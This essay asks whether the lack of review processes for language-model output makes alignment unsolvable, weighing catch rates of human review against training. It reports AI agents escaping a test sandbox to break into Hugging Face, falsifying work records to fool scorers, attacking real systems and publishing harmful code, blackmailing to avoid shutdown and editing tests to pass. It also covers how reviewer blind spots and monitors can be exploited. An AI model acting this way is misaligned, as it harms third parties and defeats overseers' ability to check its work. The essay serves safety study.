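# Review processes and language models: whether their absence makes alignment unsolvable, and what could replace them

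## The claim, and what a malicious genie is

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Alignment means that a model aims at what its developers and users intend, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Researchers disagree about how well current methods achieve this, and some doubt that any method can.

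One argument holds that alignment is unsolvable for language models because no review process lowers the chance that a model answers as a malicious genie would. A malicious genie appears to grant a request while deliberately choosing a result that the requester would reject. A review process is a repeatable procedure in which someone other than the author examines the work and can stop it or send it back. People come to trust each other's work through such processes. For example, engineers inspect code before it ships, journals send papers to referees, and auditors go through a company's accounts.

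### How developers make a language model

Training begins with a very large body of text, which a program cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network itself is a long sequence of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the true next token is x_t, the training program computes a penalty, the loss:

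loss = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The loss is small if the network gave the true token a high probability and large if it did not. The program then works out whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the loss, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. After trillions of predictions the network continues text fluently. To write an answer, the system draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

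A network at this stage may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer, so developers train it further. People or other models grade its answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. When a computer can check the result of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests, the check supplies the score, and training reinforces whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts. The score usually reflects only the result, not how the model reached it, so a model can score well without doing what the developers meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which the model searched more and more often for hidden files or for the code that graded it, and the training reinforced the habit.

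Developers then connect the model to tools such as a browser or a command line, using ordinary code called a harness. The harness turns the text predictor into an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row towards a goal.

Nobody can read the weights of such a system the way an engineer reads code. An engineer can follow what a line of code does when it runs, and names and comments record what its author wanted it to do. Nobody wrote a weight for a particular purpose. The training program set its value through many small adjustments, and the same weight may contribute to answers about both cooking and contract law. Although a full list of the weights would describe the system completely, an inspector who read it would have almost no idea what the system will do.

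Researchers have partial methods for interpreting a network's internals. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, applied them to one of its own models after an incident, to learn whether the model's stated belief about its situation matched its internal state. The company had every weight and a full transcript, and its analyses "weakly" suggested that in some cases the belief and the internal state did not match.

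### The argument from review

The researcher David Manheim similarly complained in 2024 that people misunderstand AI when they think of it as software. A programmer decides what a program should do, writes the instructions, and writes tests in advance for the behaviour she expects. A program that fails a test is incorrect, and someone with the source code can fix it. With a language model, on Manheim's account, developers choose a structure and some data, and an algorithm produces the rest. They do not request features one by one, so the model has no specification, meaning an exact statement of what it must satisfy. Nobody reviews the model itself for correctness. Developers test it on benchmarks, many of which are exams written for people, and expect it to get some things wrong. To change it, they usually train it a little more or reword the prompt rather than go back to the data and the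 algorithm, which are the nearest equivalent of source code.

The complaint now needs qualifying. Anthropic audits its models before release, which is a review of a kind, though it says the audit gave no warning of the misbehaviour that came to light in 2026. Systems engineers can also reply that they routinely build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail, without proving that any single part is correct. They measure how often a part fails and add a spare. If two independent parts each fail once in a thousand uses, both fail at once about once in a million. A language model could be one such part, inside ordinary software that restricts what it can do.

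That calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and two copies of one model share their faults. If a part could choose when to fail, an engineer could infer very little from its past record. The malicious genie matters to the argument because it is the kind of failure for which ordinary reliability figures are least useful.

Manheim's complaint concerns model review, the examination of the model that produces all the answers. The argument about genies extends to output review, the examination of one answer or action before anyone uses it. Its premises are these:

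1. Review makes human work trustworthy, because it lowers the chance that the work does harm.
2. No existing process does this for the output of a language model.
3. Without such a process, nobody can solve alignment for language models.

Premise 2, that no existing process lowers the chance of harm, has two readings. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's answers is harmful, and that a reviewer stops a fraction c of the harmful answers and passes all the good ones. The harmful share of what gets through is then

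p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

If p is 1% and c is 80%, the share falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Read literally, premise 2 means that c is zero for every existing process, so one process with a measurable catch rate refutes it. Read more charitably, it means that c is too low for the stakes. This version is harder to refute, but anyone who asserts it needs to say how high c would have to be, given that human reviewers miss faults too.

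The genie comparison implies that the catch rate, c, is not constant, which neither reading captures. A reviewer's catch rate reflects the faults that reviewers ordinarily meet. A system that chose faults the reviewer was likely to miss would lower c, perhaps close to zero, even if the reviewer had a good record of catching honest mistakes.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion goes beyond them in two places. Premise 2 covers only the review processes that exist now, but the conclusion depends on a claim about every process that could exist. Code inspection and peer review didn't exist either until people invented them. Showing that no suitable process can exist takes a separate argument, which a survey of present tools cannot supply.

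The other gap is the step from "this output cannot be shown safe" to "this model cannot be aligned". Alignment is a fact about what a model aims at, and review produces evidence about that fact. A model could aim at what its users intend even if nobody could demonstrate it, just as an accountant can be honest before an audit. Conversely, a machine-checked proof can establish that a program is correct whatever the aims of the model that wrote it. A defender of the argument could reasonably define "solving alignment" to include knowing that one has solved it. That knowledge could still come from evidence about the model as a whole, such as its training or an examination of its internals, whereas premise 2 covers only its output.

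### Kinds of genie

Writers on AI have used genies for years, mostly to discuss systems that have no malice. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided genies into those you can safely tell to "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. His example of an unsafe genie is the Outcome Pump, a mindless device containing a time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on the outcome. If the pump resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

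A man in a wheelchair tries to save his mother from a burning building with the pump. It doesn't take instructions in English, so he sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Had he ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The distance he entered left out her life, her health, her peace of mind and many other things he values. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality.

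The story is relevant to review because the pump has a Regret Button, which its designers meant as a safeguard against upsetting outcomes. The pump makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely improbable. A burning beam crushes the man before he can reach the button. The pump has no model of him and no wish to silence him, but futures in which he doesn't object score well, so it selects them. A system can therefore defeat a check on its behaviour without malice, or even a mind, if it searches widely enough for high scores.

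In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky stressed that the story is about how much a system would have to value, not what an advanced AI could understand. The same distinction appears in a 2013 slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." A sufficiently capable system will understand what a person meant by a request, but it can still have other goals and use its accurate predictions of human wishes to pursue them.

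People disagree about whether the slogan fits language models. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a dialogue between an invented optimist and pessimist, presents both sides. The optimist argues that language models learn from records of how people do things, and so reproduce human common sense along with human vocabulary. For example, given "I spilled something", a model that controls a robot plans to find a sponge and bring it over. The optimist also cites a toy experiment in which a small network trained on 80% of the addition problems modulo 59 (clock arithmetic with 59 hours) solved the rest correctly, although many other functions fit the problems it had seen. The pessimist replies by comparing the model to a captive alien who learns to act in a play. Even if she delivers an obedient character's lines perfectly, her performance is no guide to what she will do after the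 show. The two disagree about whether training on human behaviour passes on something like human aims, or only the ability to predict what people with those aims would do. Both expect good behaviour in familiar situations, so observing it cannot settle their disagreement.

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (July 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan apply the idea of a genie to everyday requests, all of which leave things out. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't need to add that she doesn't want a bag of raw beans or a stranger's cup. Schneier and Raghavan describe two ways an AI agent can go wrong. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes the words literally and delivers something the person never meant, such as a coffee plantation instead of a cup. A golem genie delivers the right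 thing but does damage in the process. Asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd everyone else out. An agent can make both mistakes in a single task. Schneier and Raghavan exclude plain failure, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, and prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks the system.

Their proposed Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what the agent did and what a reasonable person would have taken the user's request to mean. They have not given it a formula, but they describe tests that would yield one. Each task would contain a tempting shortcut that satisfies the wording of the request but that a reasonable person would refuse to take. Testers would run the same model in harnesses that allow it more or less freedom, score it on its worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also penalise stalling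 and needless refusals, since a model that never does the job would otherwise score perfectly. The coefficient would be a useful measure of behaviour, but it would not distinguish a malicious genie from a careless one, because both can take the same unreasonable action.

Both of Schneier and Raghavan's figures are indifferent genies. They grant the request as worded, or regardless of the harm to others, but they do not aim to cause harm. A malicious genie wants the part of the result that the requester would object to, and uses the apparent service as cover. Knowledge alone does not make a genie malicious, since an indifferent one may also know that the requester would object.

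Two experiments would help to distinguish honest error, indifference and malice. The first is to tell the system plainly about the harm. A system that had made an honest error will change course, and an indifferent one will carry on if the harmful route still scores well. The second is to offer a harmless route that is just as easy and scores just as well. An indifferent system has no reason to avoid that route, but a malicious one will keep choosing the harmful one.

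### One request, five answers

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that removes duplicate customer records and passes an existing set of tests. The agent could give five kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | What the developer receives | Do the tests pass? | What explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A program with a fault that the model failed to detect | Perhaps | A mistake |
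| Over-literal obedience | A program that merely stores the expected test answers, or a set of altered tests | Yes | The wording of the request |
| Indifference to side effects | A correct program, and a colleague's database gone because it was in the way | Yes | The goal, at any cost |
| Malice | A program with a flaw just outside the tests' reach | Yes | An aim to harm the developer |
| Misuse by a person | The program that a dishonest developer asked for, which also copies the customers' details | Yes | The developer's own aim |

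There are real examples of the milder rows. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes an honest error. A developer asked Claude about a crash in a tool called Vendetect, and Claude identified a cause and submitted a fix. The engineer who reviewed it had written the original function months earlier and found the explanation plausible. The fix did stop the crash, but the tool's output was now empty and the unit tests were failing. A reviewer who checked only the explanation would have accepted the fix.

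Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* illustrates over-literal obedience with a coding agent that edits failing tests so that they stop failing. It also reports a case from April 2026 in which an agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and its backups.

The same review is much more useful against some of these answers than others. Running the tests may catch the honest error but not the stored list of answers, which anyone who reads the code will spot at once. The code does not show that the database was deleted, so the reviewer has to look at the log of the agent's actions. A malicious author may have placed the flaw where this reviewer does not look. Misuse is a different problem because the developer is satisfied and the customers need protection.

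A single answer often doesn't show which row it belongs in. A missing security check could be accidental or deliberate, and the code would be the same either way. The difference is in how the system came to write that code, which is one reason people who worry about malicious genies are dissatisfied with output review.

### The incidents of July 2026

Two sets of real events test the definition. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models, including an unreleased one, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had denied them direct internet access and reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke in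 to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

In its fuller account in August, the company named reward hacking as a primary driver, along with persistence at tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. ExploitGym therefore happened to have several features that Schneier and Raghavan want in a genie benchmark: real tools, a contained environment, and some tasks with no honest solution. It did elicit genie behaviour, but the containment failed.

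In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan describe the AI behind the break-in as a genie, but not a malicious one. They think it was trying to do what OpenAI had asked and took the goal of a high score literally. That seems right about its aim, but too generous about how it behaved. OpenAI published fragments of the agents' written reasoning, which show that some noted the attack was arguably unauthorised and continued anyway. Others refused to take part.

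METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 agents took part. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work so that an automated scorer would accept cheating as a legitimate solution. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous record and warn that those agents were often unreliable.

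Such conduct meets part of the definition of a malicious genie, because the agents tried to appear to have done the task and some knew that their methods were not allowed. It lacks the aim of causing harm. Everything in the published record suggests that the agents were pursuing the score, and they disregarded the damage to Hugging Face. This distinction may not help a reviewer much, though, because an agent that falsifies its record to win points corrupts the reviewer's evidence and lowers the catch rate c just as a malicious one would.

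The OpenAI announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In each case, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

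The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that everything around it was simulated. It published harmful code, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In July Anthropic saw "no evidence" that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

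In September the company partly withdrew that judgement. It had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed, and had studied the original three in more depth. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

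This change of mind came partly from an experiment much like telling the system about the harm. Anthropic restarted the models from midway through the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when there were added clues that the attack was unauthorised, as one would expect if a mistaken assumption had played a large part. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous, and that looks like indifference or something near it. The internal model's restraint was partly luck, since it kept attacking on most of the other trajectories.

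None of this amounts to malice. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to conceal evidence, and a malicious genie would hardly have stopped when it learned that the harm was real. This conclusion rests largely on Anthropic's own investigation and on the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic acknowledges does not always include everything that drives their actions. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate independently.

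Both companies also ran their automated monitors on the records, which bears on premise 2, that no existing process lowers the chance of harm. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch such behaviour. Tests like these tend to make monitors look better than they are, because the engineers already know what they are looking for. Even so, one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident. It had accepted the model's written conclusion that the environment was a simulation.

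## What review of human work achieves

According to premise 1, review makes human work trustworthy because it lowers the chance that the work does harm. Researchers have tested this for several kinds of review, often by planting faults in the work and counting how many the reviewers find. Catch rates vary widely with the procedure, and nearly all of them are for honest mistakes.

### Code inspection

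Formal code inspection began at IBM with Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). About four people inspect a program: its designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each first studies the material alone, with a list of the kinds of error that recent inspections found most often. They then meet for at most two hours, because teams tend to find fewer errors after that. One of them, usually the programmer, explains the program in his own words while the others look for errors. They cover every piece of logic and every branch, at about 150 lines an hour. When somebody spots an error, the moderator notes its type and severity, and the team moves on without discussing a fix. The programmer makes the corrections afterwards, and the moderator checks them. If more than 5% of the material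 has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan defined an error as anything that makes the program malfunction or depart from its specification, so inspectors always had a written standard to compare the code with. He reported that inspection found 82% of the errors in a business program at the insurer Aetna. Testing found the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. In one IBM systems project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Both totals omit errors that nobody found, so the true rates may be lower. Fagan presented his data as illustrations rather than typical results.

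He also used the catch rate to estimate how many errors remained. If inspections usually catch half the errors and one inspection finds ten, about ten remain. This works only while the catch rate holds steady, which a malicious author could prevent.

Most organisations now use a lighter procedure, in which a colleague reads each change when she has time and sends comments, with no meeting or assigned roles. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for handing the job to coding agents, cites research in which most such comments concerned style, small improvements or what the author had intended. It also cites a Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. They thought reviews mainly helped to spread knowledge and keep code easy to maintain.

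Reviewers are much more likely to find a kind of flaw when they are asked to look for it. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, a code change with two security flaws: weak encryption and an error message that revealed sensitive information. Participants asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the flaws as those given no special instructions. Adding a checklist didn't significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to those flaws. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), many reviewers who had missed a common flaw found it once the researchers warned them about it, so they had been able to recognise it but hadn't been looking for it.

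### Change control on the space shuttle

Change control is a procedure for deciding which changes may enter a product and keeping all others out. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes how it worked for the shuttle's roughly 400,000 lines of flight code, where a single update could take 28 months. A change began as a written request or a fault report. A software control board evaluated and prioritized it, and a higher board approved the package of changes. At the contractor, separate groups checked that the design met the requirements, that the code followed the design, that the program ran correctly, and that only approved modules went into the release. The astronauts' directorate judged whether the change was safe to fly. Another company, Intermetrics, independently examined the software for the most critical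 phases of flight. After a contractor tailored the software for a mission, other teams rebuilt the same version and compared the two bit by bit.

*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reported that the coders and the testers answered to different bosses and competed to find errors first. One database held the history of every line of code and the reason for each change. Another recorded every error from almost 20 years of work and how it had slipped past each check. When a rounding mistake stopped the shuttle's robot arm during crew training, the group searched the rest of the code for the same pattern. It found eight instances, seven of them harmless. The other was in the routine that pointed the main antenna and could have cut off communication with the ground.

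By Fishman's account, the group found 85% of its errors before formal testing and 99.9% before delivery. Testing contributed to the second figure but could not have replaced the rest of the process. As the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) explains, engineers would have to run the software for far longer than its working life to demonstrate the very low failure rates such a system needs. One failure in ten million hours, for example, is one in more than 1,100 years on a single machine.

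The process still missed dangerous errors. James Orr, who had worked on checking the software, reviewed its record after the last flight. In *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015), he counted more than 300 errors that were still in the program when Challenger was lost in January 1986 and were found over the next 25 years. One error, present since before the first flight, would have left the control jets without fuel if the engines had failed in a particular sequence, and switching to the backup software would not have helped. Those engine failures were unlikely, but the shuttle flew 24 missions with this error, which testers found in March 1986.

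Few organisations could afford such a process, which cost well over $100 million a year, or more than $200 for every line of flight code, including backup code. The shuttle's managers planned to end the independent examination to save $3.2 million a year, but kept it only after the National Research Council's committee advised them to.

### Peer review and audit

An editor at a scientific journal first decides whether a manuscript deserves review and, if so, sends it to a few experts in the field. These referees read it in their own time and write reports on its faults, usually with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject it. The editor then makes the decision, and the authors may have to answer the criticisms and submit a new version. Referees mostly judge what the authors have written. They rarely repeat an experiment, and many never see the raw data.

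Two trials at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) measured how much referees notice. In one, *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) obtained 221 reports on a paper with eight deliberate errors. The reports mentioned two on average, and according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later overview, no referee spotted more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from the referees nor asking the referees to sign their reports made a difference.

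In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or roughly 29% to 33%, and short training courses helped only slightly. At a catch rate of 29%, three independent referees would together miss about 36% of the major errors.

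These rates may understate what referees can see, because a referee may stop looking after finding a few fatal flaws. Stopping at three protects the journal's readers as well as listing all eight would. In letters to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh and Wells responded to an article by a former BMJ editor who had used the eight-error experiment to argue that peer review doesn't work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, had been one of the referees. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more, but nobody asked her to.

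Her objection is weaker against the results of Schroter and colleagues, who reported separately on the reviewers who did not recommend rejection. These reviewers had no such reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than the others. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which was the error that reviewers detected most often. *The present and future of peer review* points out that people who know they are in an experiment may also behave differently from usual. That could have made the participants in the training trial more careful than ordinary referees.

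*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. A review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research, partly because so few people had run controlled trials of it. The Cochrane finding does not show that peer review has no benefit.

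A financial audit relies more on evidence from outside the author's own account. The auditors, who work for an independent accounting firm, first learn how the company makes its money and decide where its accounts are most likely to be wrong. They set a threshold below which an error would not matter to investors, and check how the company controls its payments and records. They pick a sample of transactions and trace each one to invoices, contracts and bank statements. They may also ask banks and customers directly to confirm what the company says it holds or is owed. The firm then signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects. Companies correct many of the errors before they publish the accounts, so outsiders can't easily measure what share of errors an auditor catches.

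### Dishonest authors

Referees usually assume that the authors did the work they describe. In her letter, Lisa Wells wrote that "without honesty, neither peer review nor online vetting will be effective". *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, describes the case of Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist who published two fraudulent papers on stem cells in the journal *Science*. In the 2005 paper he claimed to have made 11 lines of stem cells matched to patients, but the lines did not exist, and the referees missed this. A former member of his laboratory contacted a television programme, readers noticed that some published photographs were duplicates, and his university investigated. *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006.

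Auditors have failed in a similar way. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years. In June 2020 it refused to sign the latest accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in bank balances existed. By then the *Financial Times* had long been publishing doubts about Wirecard, and another accounting firm had been unable to verify much of Wirecard's reported profit.

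An instructive case in software is XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful changes for about two years and became a maintainer with the right to publish new versions. Early in 2024, two of these versions contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers. The original maintainer missed it, and so did several organisations that included the new versions in test releases of Linux. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins were using too much computing power and taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the cause to XZ Utils, and published a warning on 29 March 2024. Most widely used stable releases of Linux had not yet adopted the bad versions.

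Three cases are not enough to estimate how often review catches deceit. They are famous because review failed, and frauds stopped by a referee or colleague rarely make the news. But they show that a careful, dishonest author can pass several reviews in a row. The people who exposed these authors were mostly outside the review, and they had evidence the author did not control: an insider's knowledge, a bank's answer, or the time a login took.

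People still have good reason to trust reviewed work, because few authors set out to do harm. If one author in 10,000 is malicious and review catches none of them, only 0.01% of the work that gets through is malicious. In the formula for the harmful share that gets past review, a small p makes up for a low c. Premise 1 therefore holds for honest error, to a degree that depends on the procedure, but it overstates how much review protects people from malice.

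### Shared blind spots

More reviewers help only if they miss different things. The space shuttle had four main computers that ran the same program and compared results. In September 1981, during a simulated emergency landing in Spain, all four froze at once because they shared a fault. A fifth computer with different software took over after ten seconds.

Suppose three human reviewers each catch 60% of defects and their misses are independent. A defect survives only if all three miss it, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases.

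Now suppose that 20% of defects are invisible to all three, while each reviewer still catches 60% of the total. Each must then be catching 75% of the visible defects (0.6 ÷ 0.8) and missing 25% of them. The share that survives is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.2125,

or about 21%. An author who knows the blind spot and puts every defect there gets everything through.

| Number of reviewers | Defects that survive if misses are independent | Defects that survive if 20% are invisible to everyone | Defects that survive if the author aims at the blind spot |
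|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% | 100% |

With one reviewer, the independent and shared cases give the same result. A manager who measured each reviewer separately would therefore not detect the blind spot, however large the sample. She would have to check which defects the reviewers miss in common. With ten reviewers, far more defects survive in the shared case than in the independent one, and adding more reviewers would not bring the share that survives below 20%.

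Human reviewers miss at least some of the same errors. The reviewers Schroter and colleagues studied found biased assignment to treatments much more often than errors about a study's context, so a second or third referee would probably overlook many of the same things as the first. Giving reviewers a common starting point can make this worse. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in a set of small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers who worked alone commented on widely differing parts of the code, while those who began with a review by ChatGPT mostly looked at the places it flagged and kept 89% of its comments. This second group reported more low-severity issues than the first, but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. AI reviewers may also miss the same errors as one another.

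Adding a check that uses a different method often makes review more independent than adding another reader does. Freund found the first sign of trouble in XZ Utils without reading its code, and a bank confirms a company's balance without seeing the company's ledger. When work is both read and measured, an author who wants to deceive the reviewers has to find a flaw that neither check would reveal.

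### What else review depends on

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, points out that people are not aligned with each other either. They deceive and flatter, and some seek power. He thinks societies know fairly well how to control such people, but only while no one is much more powerful than the rest. As evidence, he cites the record of autocracy. He challenges readers to name three rulers who used absolute power mainly for the good of their people, and says he can name only one, with reservations.

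Dearnaley expects the law to fail in the same way against a person far smarter than everyone who makes or enforces it. Such a person could invent a harm that no law yet forbids, or commit an ordinary crime and never be arrested. The only restraints left would be things like love, duty, friendship and a salary, and he expects some of these to work less well on an AI.

His argument needs one qualification. The people who exposed Hwang and Jia Tan did not have to be cleverer than them, because they had evidence that the deceivers had failed to control. An institution can therefore restrain someone more able than any of its members, but its reviewers would find nothing if a system could anticipate every source of evidence.

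Several of the usual supports for review, including liability, are also weaker or work differently for a language model. Before each shuttle flight, the software group's senior manager signed a statement that the software would not endanger the vehicle. An auditor who signs a false opinion can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. A model has no money or career to lose, so the threat of liability doesn't act on it directly. The law can still hold its developer or user responsible, which gives them a reason to pay for good checks.

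Reputation deters bad work and helps reviewers decide where to look. The programmer Glyph stresses the second function in the essay *What Is Code Review For?* A reviewer learns a colleague's weak points and concentrates on them, and the colleague learns from the comments. Glyph argues that a language model makes every kind of mistake, from a beginner's to an expert's, and does not learn from feedback as a colleague would, so programmers cannot rely on review to inspect its output. That conclusion goes too far, since developers can retrain a model, and a version that has done millions of tasks has a longer record than any human author. The record may mislead, though, if the model can detect when it is being tested. Glyph advises turning each error a reviewer notices into an automatic test. The shuttle group did much the same when it corrected the process that had let an error through. This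 approach works well for language models too, because it doesn't depend on the author's goodwill.

Record-keeping also works for AI agents, and the records can be more complete than any that people keep, because ordinary software can log every action an agent takes. The agents that METR investigated in July 2026 tried to falsify such records, so the log has to be stored where the agent cannot change it.

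An agent works slowly enough for people to review its code only if someone insists on it. Glyph cites research suggesting that people cannot concentrate on more than about 400 lines of code at a time, and an agent can write that much in minutes. A company can make the agent wait for a reviewer, but it then loses much of the speed it was paying for.

Human institutions also benefit from having many separate authors. The member of Hwang's laboratory who reported him had his own values. If a laboratory consisted of copies of one model, every copy would share any fault in the model's aims, and perhaps none would object. The low rate of malice among people is an average over many individuals, so it is weak evidence about a single model that does the work of thousands of people.

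Of the conditions that make review work, rough equality of ability between author and reviewer is the hardest to replace. A company can spend money to protect its logs and slow its agents down, but it can't make a reviewer understand work that is beyond her. Fagan's inspectors could follow the program because they were programmers themselves, and a referee usually knows enough to have written a similar paper. The condition still holds when a model is no more able than its reviewers, and Dearnaley is not very worried about such systems. As a model becomes more capable, its reviewers will understand less of what it produces, and it will be better at predicting what they will miss.

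## Whether training lowers the chance of a harmful output

Training can reduce harm even when nobody can follow a model's finished work, because it acts before the model writes anything. In the formula for the harmful share that gets past review, the reviewer determines the catch rate c, while training lowers p, the fraction of answers that are harmful before review. Premise 2, that no existing process lowers the chance of harm, is true only if neither training nor inspection lowers it.

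### How developers train a model to behave

The most familiar method uses human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, the preference model, to give every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The language model then answers new requests, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. It also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, since a model trained only to raise its score might produce gibberish that the preference model happens to rate highly. If r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

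Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to some request are harmful, and that the preference model scores them 5β below the others. Ideal training cuts their share to about 0.007%, or one in 15,000, but never to zero, because the multiplier is always positive. If the harmful answers instead impress the graders and score 5β above the others, the same training raises their share from 1% to 60%. Graders who consistently make the same mistake therefore teach the model to give bad answers, whereas an ordinary reviewer's mistake lets only one through.

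Training has a large effect on how models respond to ordinary requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred a model trained with human feedback to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights.

A written constitution replaces many of the human choices with principles in plain English. In the method introduced in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten version. Later a model, rather than a person, uses the principles to pick the less harmful of two answers. Because the standard is written down, anyone can dispute it, although a model still has to interpret it.

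OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about rules before it answers. The developers first include the rules with each request and keep the responses that apply them well. They then remove the rules from the requests and train the model on those responses, including the written reasoning, so that it learns to recall the rules. A model that can recall a rule may be able to apply it to a case unlike any of its examples, whereas a model trained only on examples has to infer what they had in common.

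### Experiments in which misbehaviour fell

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to stop him from shutting them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this out. The researchers tested models in three kinds of scenario, in which a model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. These models were pretrained before the blackmail scenario was published, so their pretraining data could not have included it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers compared several kinds of further training.

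| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of a model refusing the bait in similar traps | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar refusals, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals of this second kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

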